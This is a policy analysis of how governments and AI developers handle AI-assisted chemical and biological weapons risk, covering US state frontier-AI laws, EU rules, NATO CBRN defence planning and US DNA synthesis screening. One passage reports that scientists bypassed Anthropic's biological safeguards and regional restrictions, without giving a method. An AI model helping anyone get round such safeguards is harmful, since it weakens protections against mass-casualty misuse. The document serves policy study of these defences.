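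If the company decides to release the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction would be reasonable here because a detailed account of the test could help an attacker, but ordinary readers then couldn't tell whether the company had drawn the right conclusion.

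Illinois deals with part of this problem by requiring an annual audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the auditor checks compliance, so it must find out whether the developer applied any safeguards its framework promises for such a model, and needn't decide whether they would stop an attacker.

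The table compares the duties that follow from the test result itself.

| Law | What the developer must document | Who must be told | Outside check | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of the test and its results, if it releases the model | The public, at release; the state, if the assessment concerns internal use | None | Whatever its own framework promises |
| New York | As in California | As in California | None | As in California |
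| Illinois | As in California, in machine-readable form | As in California | An annual audit of compliance | As in California |
| EU Act and code | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office, normally before release | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | The developer must reduce the risk until it meets its own published criteria |

Only the European rules require the developer to make the model safer regardless of what its framework promises. In the three states, the company could respond to the test by weakening its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is only a little stricter than Anthropic's current practice of publishing a change log. The difference is that California's attorney general could sue a large developer that broke its framework without changing it first, or that lied about following it.

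### Guidance that names the weapons

Governments also name the risk in documents that have no legal force, which developers can ignore. In July 2024 NIST published AI 600-1, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The first of the twelve risks it lists is "CBRN information or capabilities", which covers easier access to dangerous information and weapons-design help. NIST's draft AI 800-1 addresses the misuse of general-purpose models, and its January 2025 version includes an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

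State laws could give such guidance indirect legal force. California and Illinois require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer whose framework says it will test its models according to NIST's guidance must then do so or change the framework. NIST cannot impose binding duties itself, but it can influence the duties of companies that choose to adopt its methods.

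China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, also lists the danger of losing control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It omits radiological weapons and includes missiles, a means of delivery that the Western lists leave out. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, but it shows that Chinese officials recognise much the same danger, which would help if governments ever tried to negotiate a common threshold.

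### Congress and the companies' own proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. In the November 2026 update of its briefing on AI and biosecurity, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law giving an agency broad powers to regulate AI, either in general or in biology. The country also has no single federal law governing biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain dangerous agents and toxins.

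Recent federal policies place few requirements on AI developers. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research covers plans to create a dangerous agent that was first designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the development of design software, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country is involved. The November policy on DNA synthesis screening places duties on suppliers and their customers. Neither policy specifically requires AI developers to test models that could help someone make a weapon.

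When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, he presented it as part of a national framework that states would build without Washington, the Daily Herald reported. He accused many federal politicians of being captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. But the largest developers have asked for federal rules, at least in public.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. It would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, mitigate them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The duty to mitigate would make the proposal considerably stronger than the state laws. It is narrower in one respect, because biological weapons are the only CBRN weapons it names, even though Anthropic's own policy has thresholds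 for chemical weapons.

OpenAI made a similar request in September, asking Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On 15 September it endorsed three narrower bills: the SCALE Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. A spokesperson said the bills would help stop AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*).

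Judging by their titles, these bills seem to be mainly about data and technical standards. Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) gives the full name of the SCALE Biology Act in Spanish, which refers to standards and calibration for American leadership in engineering biology. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that closely matches the title of the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. It would direct NIST to set definitions and standards that make biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Good standards could help people build defences, but they would also help people train more capable biological models. OpenAI gives up little by endorsing such bills, because a data standard doesn't restrict what it may release.

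OpenAI's fourth endorsement would restrict the company more. It backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would require leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators to assess their models' safety. In the example above, embedded evaluators could see the result when the biologists did, instead of reading a summary months later.

President Trump opposes regulating the AI industry because he thinks it would slow the United States in its competition with China. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but not by enough to override a veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. She would have to reintroduce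 the bill anyway, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

A statute is harder to change than a company's policy, but companies and governments that dislike it still have several chances to weaken or override it. One is the fight over which state laws a federal statute would override. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, so a weak federal law with broad pre-emption could cancel the duties in all three states at once. SB 53 also gives way to the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer where they strictly conflict with it. Legislatures can also weaken a bill before it takes effect. New York's final act dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts and set lower fines than the original proposal.

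### Whether the definitions will last

Critics of legislation object that AI changes too quickly for fixed definitions. This objection is stronger against the laws' numerical thresholds than against their description of a weapon. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, so training a dangerous model may eventually take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

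From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. The Illinois agency must recommend any updates to the act as a whole, but its first report isn't due until January 2029. Anthropic, by comparison, issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

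California's list of definitions for annual review doesn't include catastrophic risk. The omission matters less than it otherwise would because the definition's phrase "expert-level assistance" doesn't refer to a particular technology. It applies equally well to a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that directs a laboratory.

The exclusion for public information may cause more trouble. A rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source, but people copy chatbot answers onto ordinary websites, and a developer could argue that such a page is a public source "other than a foundation model". If courts agreed, the law would cover less of what models produce as more of it was posted online. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year, and a legislature could do the same.

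The EU has a better way to keep its rules from going out of date. Its Act sets the general duty and leaves most of the detail about CBRN risks to the code, which officials can revise without amending the Act. The drawback is that companies can decline to sign the code.

### Disclosure without a required level of safety

The more serious objection is that most of these laws require a company to describe its precautions but not to make sure they are good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for not requiring developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. Under that law, a developer could find that its model gives expert-level help with a weapon, publish an honest summary, follow an undemanding framework, and release the model legally.

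The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the stated aim of creating more transparency, and it acknowledges that safety depends "in part on frontier developers taking due care". California's findings are nearly identical. Both legislatures therefore still rely on developers' judgement for the safeguards themselves.

Defenders of the laws can reply that a duty to follow one's own framework turns promises into obligations, and this is true when the promises are precise. If a framework commits a company to using particular classifiers once a model crosses a threshold, leaving them out is a violation. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since nobody can sue them for breaking a commitment they never made. Stelling and colleagues found that companies were already writing that they "may consider" important steps, and lawyers now have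 another reason to prefer that wording. Companies can also keep their more ambitious plans out of the document the law covers, as Anthropic's separate framework for California allows it to do.

California defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a document with no real mitigations doesn't qualify. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework. The threat of a public lawsuit for misleading people about biological weapons probably deters companies more than the fine does.

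Another reply is that nobody yet knows how to write a reliable safety standard. Anthropic's biology tests no longer show clearly whether a model is dangerous, and legislators can't be expected to do better than the biologists. Published assessments would at least give them evidence from every large developer. The reply is a fair reason to begin with disclosure, but it's less convincing for the lower thresholds, where companies already use classifiers, monitoring and security controls without waiting for certainty. A law could require similar safeguards from every developer of a comparably capable model, and leave for later the harder question of what would stop an expert team.

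Legislators are slowly adding outside checks. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which regulate AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 2029 auditors must register with the state, and they can't audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The main incentive to hire one is that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm.

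Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. His order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Lau and colleagues report that in Washington, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. SB 53 gives California's officials no such authority. The European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market.

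## The case for treating the risk as a defence task

The laws described above apply to developers. They can't help a developer identify who is trying to build a weapon, and they can't stop a group that already has what it needs. Governments can find such groups through their intelligence services and act against them with police and armed forces, so some people would treat AI-assisted weapons as a new part of an existing defence problem.

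### What states can do that companies can't

States maintain specialist troops, laboratories and stocks of protective equipment to prepare for CBRN attacks. Most of this work doesn't depend on how an attacker got the weapon. Soldiers who clean nerve agent off a vehicle do the same job whether the attacker learned chemistry from a chatbot or at university. These defences would still be useful even if AI turned out to add very little to the danger.

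States also have secret intelligence. A developer can see that somebody has asked a suspicious question, but an intelligence service might know whether he has rented a laboratory, joined a terrorist group or started working for a foreign government, which the developer usually can't see.

A company that spots a dangerous user can close the account and report the user, but it can't do much more. NATO's CBRN Defence Policy (2022) lists far stronger measures, including intercepting materials at sea, disabling weapons and responding against the source of an attack. NATO also counts good defences as a deterrent, because an enemy gains less from using a weapon if the target can carry on fighting.

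Some likely attackers are governments, whereas the companies' thresholds mostly describe beginners and small expert teams. In *How the US and Europe can deter and respond*, an Atlantic Council think tank report, Dickinson, Arick and Finch (2025) expect Russia to keep using chemical weapons in Europe for another five to ten years, but think it is less likely to use biological ones. A government can run its own models without safeguards, so a classifier on a commercial chatbot would do little to stop it.

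NATO was slow to mention AI by name in this context. In the 2022 policy, which came out five months before ChatGPT, allies warned that new technologies could help people find new manufacturing processes and get round controls on materials, but their examples were nanotechnology, synthetic biology and additive manufacturing (3D printing). In its July 2025 CBRN Defence Concept, NATO (2025) added that people could misuse AI to design highly toxic chemicals and contagious biological agents. This warning is about new weapons, so it is closer to the expert team in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to the beginner in CB-1.

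### From a policy to a target

The 2022 policy replaced one from 2009. Its two main commitments are that allies will have the military capabilities to keep operating after a CBRN attack and that their societies will be able to withstand one. NATO can't deliver either by itself, since it regards CBRN defence as "a fundamentally national responsibility".

The 2025 concept turns these commitments into more specific guidance by describing three levels of skill. Everyone in the armed forces needs the basic level, which is the ability to recognise, survive and report an attack. Selected people in ordinary units need the enhanced level so that their units can continue their missions. Dedicated CBRN units need the specialised level.

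This guidance feeds into the NATO Defence Planning Process, a cycle in which allies agree what each of them should supply. As NATO describes it, the process takes four years and has five steps:

1. Allies agree on political guidance, which sets out how many operations the alliance should be able to conduct, and of what size and kind.
2. NATO's two strategic commands work out what forces this would take and put them on a single list, the Minimum Capability Requirements.
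3. Planners divide the list into a package of targets for each ally, on the principle of fair burden-sharing. The allies approve each package by "consensus minus one", so no ally can veto its own. Defence ministers then agree to take the targets into their national plans.
4. NATO staff help allies meet the targets, often through joint projects. This step never stops.
5. Twice in each cycle, NATO staff review every ally's forces and plans, including its financial plans. Ministers normally endorse a report on the results in June of even-numbered years.

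NATO's process for setting targets is much stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which each company chose its own thresholds. A NATO member does not make the final decision on its own targets, and other governments regularly review what it has done to meet them. The targets also determine how much each country needs to invest, according to the German Federal Government's *Germany takes on more responsibility*.

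But NATO can't compel its members to raise taxes or spend money on defence, as two of its senior officials, Lapsley and Vandier (2025), acknowledge in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*. CBRN defence also isn't one of the fourteen domains in NATO's defence planning process, which include cyber defence, medical support and nuclear deterrence. It does have a permanent expert body, the Joint CBRN Defence Capability Development Group, but CBRN requirements have to compete with all the others.

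NATO's planning cycle is slow compared with the pace of AI development. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, which leads the work on requirements, ministers approved the political guidance behind the current targets in February 2023. That was seven months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Ministers adopted the targets on 5 June 2025, nearly six weeks before NATO published the concept that mentions AI. Planners can revise a particular requirement outside the normal cycle, but AI will probably influence the next set of targets more than this one.

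### One capability, from the policy to the field

Decontamination means removing or neutralising a hazardous substance on people, equipment and buildings. The 2022 policy commits allies to having forces that can recover from an attack, and warns that new technologies could produce substances that resist decontamination. Under the 2025 concept, soldiers take immediate measures to protect themselves, trained people in each unit do what is needed to keep it operating, and specialist units handle the harder work.

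Planners then decide how many specialist units the alliance needs. Suppose its defence plans require ten decontamination units and allies have seven. The planners assign one of the missing three to a medium-sized ally, and the other 31 allies approve the target over its objections. That ally's government must include the unit in its plans, and its parliament must fund the vehicles, equipment and soldiers.

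Some countries have a dedicated budget for such purchases. In the United States, the Defense Department's Chemical and Biological Defense Program pays to develop and buy detectors, protective clothing, decontamination equipment and medical countermeasures for the armed forces. Congress must approve its funding every year, so it is a budget line in the sense used earlier.

Smaller allies can save money by buying together. Ten countries, including Albania, Latvia and the United States, have set up a framework to buy protective equipment jointly, and nine have a similar one for detection, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. Common technical standards also help. A manufacturer probably wouldn't make a different screw thread for each country, but it can sell the same mask filter in Slovenia, Spain and Estonia because all three follow NATO's standards.

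The ally's specialists can train at the Joint CBRN Defence Centre of Excellence in Vyškov, Czechia, which NATO activated in 2007. Thirteen allies sponsor and staff the centre, and Austria, which is not a NATO member, also contributes. A small country can also consult experts it could not afford to employ, because the centre has a "reachback" team that NATO says gives commanders scientific advice during operations, around the clock if necessary.

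Once the unit is ready, its government can assign it to the Combined Joint CBRN Defence Task Force, which consists of a battalion and a smaller team that assesses incidents. One ally leads the task force for 12 months at a time, under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. About eight countries usually contribute to each rotation. Their troops mostly stay in their own countries and come together for training and exercises.

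NATO exercises test whether members' CBRN defences work together. At Toxic Trip 23, in September 2023, about 500 people from 18 NATO countries practised restoring operations at a Belgian air base after simulated CBRN attacks. Two months earlier, at Precise Response 23, teams from 14 countries worked on standardising their decontamination procedures. That exercise took place at Suffield, Canada, one of the few places in NATO where troops can legally train with small quantities of real chemical agents.

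In the last step, NATO's reviewers compare the ally's forces with its targets, and other officials keep the instructions up to date. In March 2026, the panel responsible for CBRN doctrine and terminology held its 46th meeting and worked on procedures for use at sea, according to MARSEC COE's *46th Meeting of the Joint CBRN Defence Capability Development Group* (2026). The panel will meet again whether or not CBRN weapons are in the news, and few company safety frameworks have similar continuity.

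The task force is much better suited to a chemical attack during an expected war than to a surprise attack. European Security & Defence reports that the task force's components take between two and 20 days to deploy unless NATO has already put them on alert, because the arrangement assumes some warning that security is worsening. A terrorist who had worked alone with a chatbot might give no warning. If he released a disease whose cases doubled every four days, there would be 32 times as many cases after the 20 days that the slowest components can take to deploy.

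### What NATO asks of civil bodies and industry

Under NATO's own documents, civilian national authorities lead the response to an attack on a city, and the military helps only when they ask, under guidelines that allies adopted in 2019. Commanders weigh each request against its cost, its legality and their forces' readiness to fight, so they could easily refuse one made during a war. Allies also agree in the 2022 policy that governments and first responders should have everything they need to deal with a CBRN incident on their own territory.

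The non-binding guidelines recommend that civil and military authorities share stockpiles, learn each other's plans in peacetime, and rehearse for an attack that comes without notice, before people or supplies are in place. This advice is sensible, and it covers the lone attacker much better than the task force does.

COVID-19 tested these arrangements on a very large scale. NATO records that allies helped each other mainly with logistics, including airlift, "rather than primarily public health, medical, or direct CBRN assistance". Transport aircraft may be an armed force's most useful asset in a pandemic. The experience supports giving the military a role in biological defence, but it is weak evidence for putting defence ministries in charge of it.

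NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement connects these plans to AI more directly. NATO warns that generative AI could increase the risk of people using accessible research to create new types of biological weapon. It wants capability targets to cover the use of biotechnology in CBRN defence, and allies to watch for new ways states and other groups might obtain weapons. It also sees benefits, such as sensors that use AI to detect and identify CBRN threats.

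The strategy would have allies limit access to biological data that potential adversaries could use to develop new weapons. These limits could matter a great deal for biological AI tools, which learn from such data. They may also conflict with the bills in Congress that OpenAI has endorsed, at least one of which seems intended to make biological data easier to use in AI models. Governments could pursue both aims by protecting the most dangerous data and standardising the rest, but somebody would have to decide which data to protect.

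NATO asks much less of industry than of governments. In the 2022 policy, it says only that it will try to work more with relevant industry groups on how innovation affects CBRN risks. In the 2024 strategy, it invites allies to invest more in certain biotechnologies "on a voluntary basis". It also requires companies in its innovation programmes to follow principles of responsible use, such as safety, lawfulness and informed consent. These programmes are DIANA, which supports new defence technologies, and the NATO Innovation Fund. A large AI developer outside these programmes has no duties under either document.

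### Hersman and Nelson's argument

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), an essay published in TIME in February 2026, argues that governments and AI companies need to work together far more closely. It begins with a briefing in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a White House office building. The tubes held ingredients that, he said, could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. He reported that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested targets and weather conditions for an attack.

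Hersman and Nelson take this as a sign of how quickly AI has lowered the barriers. It got officials' attention, but it is poor evidence of uplift, because Casagrande was already an expert and the story includes no comparison with what he could have found without the chatbot.

The paper accepts that governments and companies have responded. It mentions the defensive measures in America's AI Action Plan and the UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which it describes as making chemical and biological defence a priority. It also credits the companies with promising at Seoul to reduce risks across the full range of CBRN weapons and explosives. That credit is too generous, since the Seoul text doesn't name any of these weapons.

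Their main complaint is that people who work on AI safety think too much about one kind of attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist". As a result, they say, terrorist groups and states get dangerously little scrutiny, as do chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. The technical steps for making and using sarin, a nerve agent, are completely different from those for a virus, so a test of whether a model can help with one is little evidence of whether it can help with the other. Each type of weapon needs its own test, but some companies publish results for pandemic risks without giving details for chemical or explosive attacks.

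These weapons could kill many people and devastate communities, even if none of them could cause a pandemic. Hersman and Nelson want more attention paid to the most probable attacks, not only the most apocalyptic. They add that AI could help people evade export controls and hide their tracks, which is useful to any weapons programme but which a virology test wouldn't detect.

They also argue that ignoring smaller attacks makes a pandemic more likely, because someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". This fits awkwardly with their point that the two kinds of weapon require different technical steps, since practising with one would then teach little about making the other. The argument works better as a point about intentions. Someone who asks a model for help with sarin has revealed that he may want to kill people, which is worth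 knowing whatever he tries next.

Hersman and Nelson then explain why neither companies nor governments can fix the problem alone. Companies lack the classified intelligence that would show them which threats are realistic, and they can't make laws or treaties. Governments don't fully understand what the models can do, and they can't see the records of suspicious users. They propose public-private partnerships to combine this information. People with security clearances in companies and government would work with each other and with outside organisations to look for threats that none of them could see alone.

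A hypothetical case shows what such a partnership might catch. A developer notices a customer asking how to import a restricted chemical without a licence, but does nothing because he could just be a careless businessman. An intelligence service suspects that a firm at the same address buys supplies for a foreign weapons programme, but doesn't know what the firm is trying to obtain. Neither has enough evidence to act, but staff with security clearance who could see both records would have good reason to investigate.

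This is the best part of the essay, because it identifies information that already exists but that nobody can put together. Hersman and Nelson are less convincing when they suggest that leading laboratories have backtracked on safety commitments partly for lack of classified data. Anthropic weakened its promises twelve days after the essay appeared, but the main reasons it gave were competition and ambiguous test results. Better intelligence might have made Anthropic's threat models more realistic without making it easier for the company to stop while its rivals carried on.

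The essay also doesn't discuss who would pay for the partnerships or when a company should hand a user's records to an intelligence service. Hersman and Nelson concede that their plan would require more innovation than anything tried before, so it can't simply copy NATO's existing arrangements.

### Neglect after the Cold War

The defence view depends on governments maintaining CBRN defence once they have made it a permanent task. However, Dickinson and colleagues find that NATO allies, including the United States, have given it a lower priority since the Cold War.

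The report is based on two scenario exercises in January 2025, interviews with officials and experts, and secondary research, so its finding seems to reflect informed judgement more than a count of budgets or troops. But NATO's own account is consistent with it. In the 2022 policy, allies acknowledged that they had made progress but still had shortfalls, which only national money could fix. Three years later, in the concept, NATO was still telling them to invest.

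A lack of policies or institutions can't explain this neglect, because allies kept creating both while many of them let the underlying capabilities decline. NATO launched an initiative on weapons of mass destruction in 1999, opened a centre for the subject at its headquarters in 2000, created the CBRN battalion in 2003, and adopted the 2009 policy.

Lapsley and Vandier describe a general problem that may explain part of it. For about thirty years, NATO's planning process asked allies to maintain heavy forces for defending one another, but most operations took place abroad and called for lighter forces. Governments had to choose between the forces NATO had asked for and the ones they were using. Equipment for a large war in Europe, including much of what troops need to survive chemical attacks, would have been easy to postpone. Lapsley and Vandier don't discuss CBRN defence specifically, so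 this is only a plausible explanation.

The same difficulties appear to persist. At the Vyškov centre's annual conference in October 2025, Brigadier General Wojciech Ozga, who commands a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre, praised NATO's ability to identify lessons from the war in Ukraine. But *Rethinking CBRN Defence* (Bosmanova, 2026) reports that institutional inertia and allies' differing views of the threat still make it hard to apply those lessons quickly.

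A NATO government can therefore fall short of its promises, much as a company can. Anthropic could weaken its promises by rewriting its policy, while a NATO government can leave its written promise in place and fail to buy the equipment. The government's failure may be harder for the public to notice because no change log records it.

### What the 2025 spending pledge changes

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies promised to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2035. The plan set aside 3.5 per cent for core defence, according to Polskie Radio's *NATO defence ministers agree on new capability targets* (2025). The other 1.5 per cent is for related spending, which can include civil preparedness. CBRN defence could benefit from both parts, since soldiers' protective equipment would count as core defence and preparations for mass casualties as related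 spending.

With the pledge in place, countries can no longer excuse neglecting CBRN defence by saying that their overall defence budgets are too small. A country with a GDP of €1 trillion that raised core defence spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP would have another €15 billion a year. By comparison, the European Union's entire stockpile of CBRN response equipment in Finland has a budget of €242 million over several years, so even a small share of the new money could pay for a great deal of CBRN defence.

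But the country could spend all €15 billion on air defence and still keep its pledge, which fixes only a total. The capability targets specify what the money should buy. NATO says the top priorities in the 2025 targets include air and missile defence, long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations. It doesn't name CBRN defence. Allies may still have lower-priority CBRN targets, but a finance minister who has to make cuts will probably cut those first.

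The total is also uncertain. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, predicts political and financial difficulties in many countries, and probably delays. Allies set their previous target, 2 per cent of GDP, in 2014. Only six had met it by 2021, but 23 of the 32 had by 2025, according to RealClearWorld's *Summit Shows NATO Is Serious About Collective Security* (2025).

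Most of that improvement came after 2021, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Governments seem to have responded more to the war than to their agreed target. If so, CBRN defence may well recover, since Ukrainian officers report that irritant chemicals have been used as weapons on the battlefield. But the money would go mainly to protecting soldiers from chemical attack. Governments would have no such visible reason to spend on defence against an AI-assisted biological attack until after one had happened.

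## The case for funding defences outside the model

Some defences against a biological attack are worth paying for even if no attack happens. A system that detects a new disease early is useful whether the disease came from a laboratory or a farm, and so is a factory that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. Other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, make it harder for attackers to get what they need. Some people would therefore spend the next dollar on these defences rather than on safer models.

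Supporters of defences outside the model start from the fact that a model produces only information. Someone who wants a biological weapon must still obtain materials and do skilled physical work, and may fail at either. Researchers have tested in laboratory trials how much a model helps beginners with that work. A DNA supplier can refuse an order without knowing whether the idea came from a chatbot, a textbook or the customer's own training. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing about biology and being able to use it.

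Automation may weaken the physical barrier. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. But people still had to keep the laboratory running. A company that rents out such a laboratory could also check its customers, much as a DNA supplier does.

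Safeguards on models work only where developers install them. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), people can download open-source models, modify them and run them without any company watching. Commercial safeguards also fail sometimes. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including its restrictions on users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic didn't claim that they meant harm, so the episode isn't good evidence that attackers have benefited.

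Better detection and medicines also help against natural outbreaks. In 2024 the H5N1 bird flu virus spread from American poultry to cattle and infected more than 70 people. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, data on the spread were incomplete, preventive measures came slowly, and mass production of a vaccine would have required extra federal money and changes to production lines.

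Suppose, for illustration, that a country expects a serious natural outbreak every 20 years and a serious attack every 200. Over 200 years, it would need disease monitoring for about eleven events, and a safeguard that works only against attackers for about one. An attack could be far worse than a natural outbreak, so these frequencies don't settle how to divide the money. But the natural outbreaks alone could justify the monitoring.

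### How suppliers screen an order

Laboratories commonly order custom DNA online. Before making it, a careful supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to fill the order. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

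The customer check is necessary because a match doesn't prove bad intent. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness arm (ASPR), explains official American guidance, which also recommends verifying anyone who later receives the material and keeping records of each transfer. These records could help investigators trace a sequence after an attack.

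Many suppliers follow a common screening protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. Gammack has a commercial interest in asking for mandatory screening, because it would impose the same costs on his competitors. But the problem he describes is real, and it closely resembles the one Anthropic cited when it weakened its promises to delay models.

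Certification is meant to solve this problem by having an outsider test whether a supplier screens its orders. The number of suppliers that take part matters. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a private funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Buying DNA should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and it should be hard for the public to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

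A simple calculation explains the last goal. If 80 of 100 suppliers screen orders, and 90 per cent of those 80 would catch a dangerous one, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being refused. An attacker who knew which 20 didn't screen could order from one of them with no chance of being refused.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

American screening rules have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to Executive Order 14110, which made screening a condition of federal funding. The White House published the detailed requirements in April 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace them, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

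The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

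NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what a certified supplier must do:

- screen every order above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy therefore regulates suppliers mainly through their customers. A supplier can decline certification without breaking any law, but it then loses every buyer with a federal grant. A buyer who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one who falsely claims to comply could face a case under the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their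 staff buy.

NIST has the hardest job. It must write the standards for screening and verification, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both software and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. Verification most distinguishes the policy from an honour system, but it is also the part most exposed to a budget cut, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

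The largest gap in the screening requirement is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal money. Suppose two laboratories want the same sequence. One has a federal grant and must use a certified supplier. The other is a start-up with private investors and can buy from anyone. The start-up may well choose a certified supplier that screens all its customers, but it could instead use one that serves only private buyers and does no screening. An attacker is much more likely to be in the start-up's position than to have a federal grant.

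The White House wants to encourage screening of all orders, but the policy includes no way to enforce this. Certification could even make things slightly worse in one respect. Grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified, so it may become easier to work out which ones aren't. Monrad and colleagues want to keep that information uncertain. The problem would disappear if every supplier had to screen.

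The policy's rules for benchtop machines are also incomplete. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines but doesn't require it.

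Congress could close most of these gaps. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and require binding rules within a year of enactment. One president has already discarded another's rules in this field, and a statute would be much harder to revoke than an executive policy.

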